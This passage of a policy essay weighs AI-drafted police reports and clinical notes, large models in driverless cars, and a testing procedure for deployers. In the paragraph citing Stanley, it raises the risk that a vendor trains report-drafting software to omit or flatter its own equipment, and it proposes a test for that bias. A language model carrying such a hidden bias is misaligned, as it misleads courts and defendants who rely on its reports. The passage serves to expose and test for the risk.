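Errors are also likely to be most common where they matter most. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that automatic transcription worked well for routine traffic stops but missed key details or repeated phrases in chaotic scenes. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), police have so far judged such tools mainly on acceptance and time saved, not on whether the output matches the footage. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of another drafting system, mentions promising feedback from a pilot with 326 police agencies, but officers can like a tool that makes mistakes they do not notice.

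Even the time savings are doubtful. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial, and Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that the tool did not save time. In 2024 Ian Adams and colleagues published a randomised trial of 755 reports by 85 officers, in which AI drafting did not significantly change how long the reports took to write.

Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company selling both police equipment and software that drafts police reports could train the software to leave out the equipment or make it look good. A force could test for this by checking drafts about incidents in which the supplier's equipment failed.

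Defendants need to know that AI produced a statement before they can contest it. *From Weapons to Events* adds that they need the relevant footage, the model version, the output log and the error rates for similar recordings. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose on the report itself that AI was used to draft it, and to keep the first draft. The draft lets the defence see what the officer changed, but it does not show which errors the officer missed.

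AI-drafted clinical notes have a better record. A doctor can usually read the draft within minutes of seeing the patient, and Agweyu and colleagues mention a pilot trial in Japan in which notes drafted by a model and reviewed by staff were better than notes written by staff alone. In 2025, however, Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found that 1.47 per cent contained something the consultation did not support. If errors were spread evenly, about 36 per cent of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^30). Because doctors have to sign the whole note, a per-sentence error rate can make a tool look much safer than it is for them.

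### Large models in cars

Developers of driverless cars have also begun to use large general models. Waymo, for example, has described a component trained with the help of Google's Gemini model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Under Relins and Birks's rule, this component would make the whole car a general-purpose system, even though the car still only steers, brakes and accelerates. Regulators can count injuries per million miles whatever kind of model the car uses, so the rule fits software that writes reports better than software that drives.

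Vehicle regulators ask mostly about the car's behaviour and the company's methods. The United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. A general-purpose model makes the safety case harder to write, because the company cannot list everything the model learned from text and images unrelated to driving. The company should therefore test what the car does when the model misreads a scene, and repeat the tests for each new version.

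Some experimental driving models also write out reasons for their manoeuvres. After a crash, investigators should treat such text as a clue and test it by replaying the scene.

An engineer at a transport company might ask a language model to list the hazards for a safety case. The engineer can check each hazard on the list, but finding a missing one takes an independent analysis.

### A procedure for deployers

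A hospital that wants a model to draft referral letters could take the following steps, which would also work for a police force that wants summaries of interviews.

1. **Fix the task.** "Draft a referral letter from this consultation's notes, for the doctor who saw the patient" is specific enough to test, but "help with paperwork" is not. The hospital should build the instructions into the tool so that users cannot easily turn it to other tasks.
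2. **Look for a narrower tool.** A form that copies the patient's medicines from the record cannot invent a drug. If no such tool does the job, the hospital should write down why.
3. **Test on local cases.** Doctors who have not seen the drafts list what each letter must contain, and then count inventions and omissions separately. If 300 letters contain no dangerous error, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. The hospital should also plant errors to see how many the doctors catch, and time the whole process, including the checking.
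4. **Limit what the output may trigger.** A signed letter may go to a specialist, but nobody may use the draft to refuse a referral or decide how urgent it is. In policing, a summary could direct an officer to part of a recording but should not be grounds for an arrest.
5. **Record its use.** The hospital keeps the notes, the instructions, the model version, the first draft and the signed letter. A label stays on the text wherever it goes, so that someone who later relies on it for a more serious decision knows to return to the source.
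6. **Test again when the model changes.** The contract should require the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version available until the hospital has finished.

If checking a letter properly takes as long as writing one, the hospital should abandon the project at the third step unless the letters are clearly better. It must also expect some staff to use public chatbots whatever the policy. Staff should be able to report this without automatic punishment, because nobody can correct an AI-generated claim in a patient's record or a police briefing without knowing where it came from.
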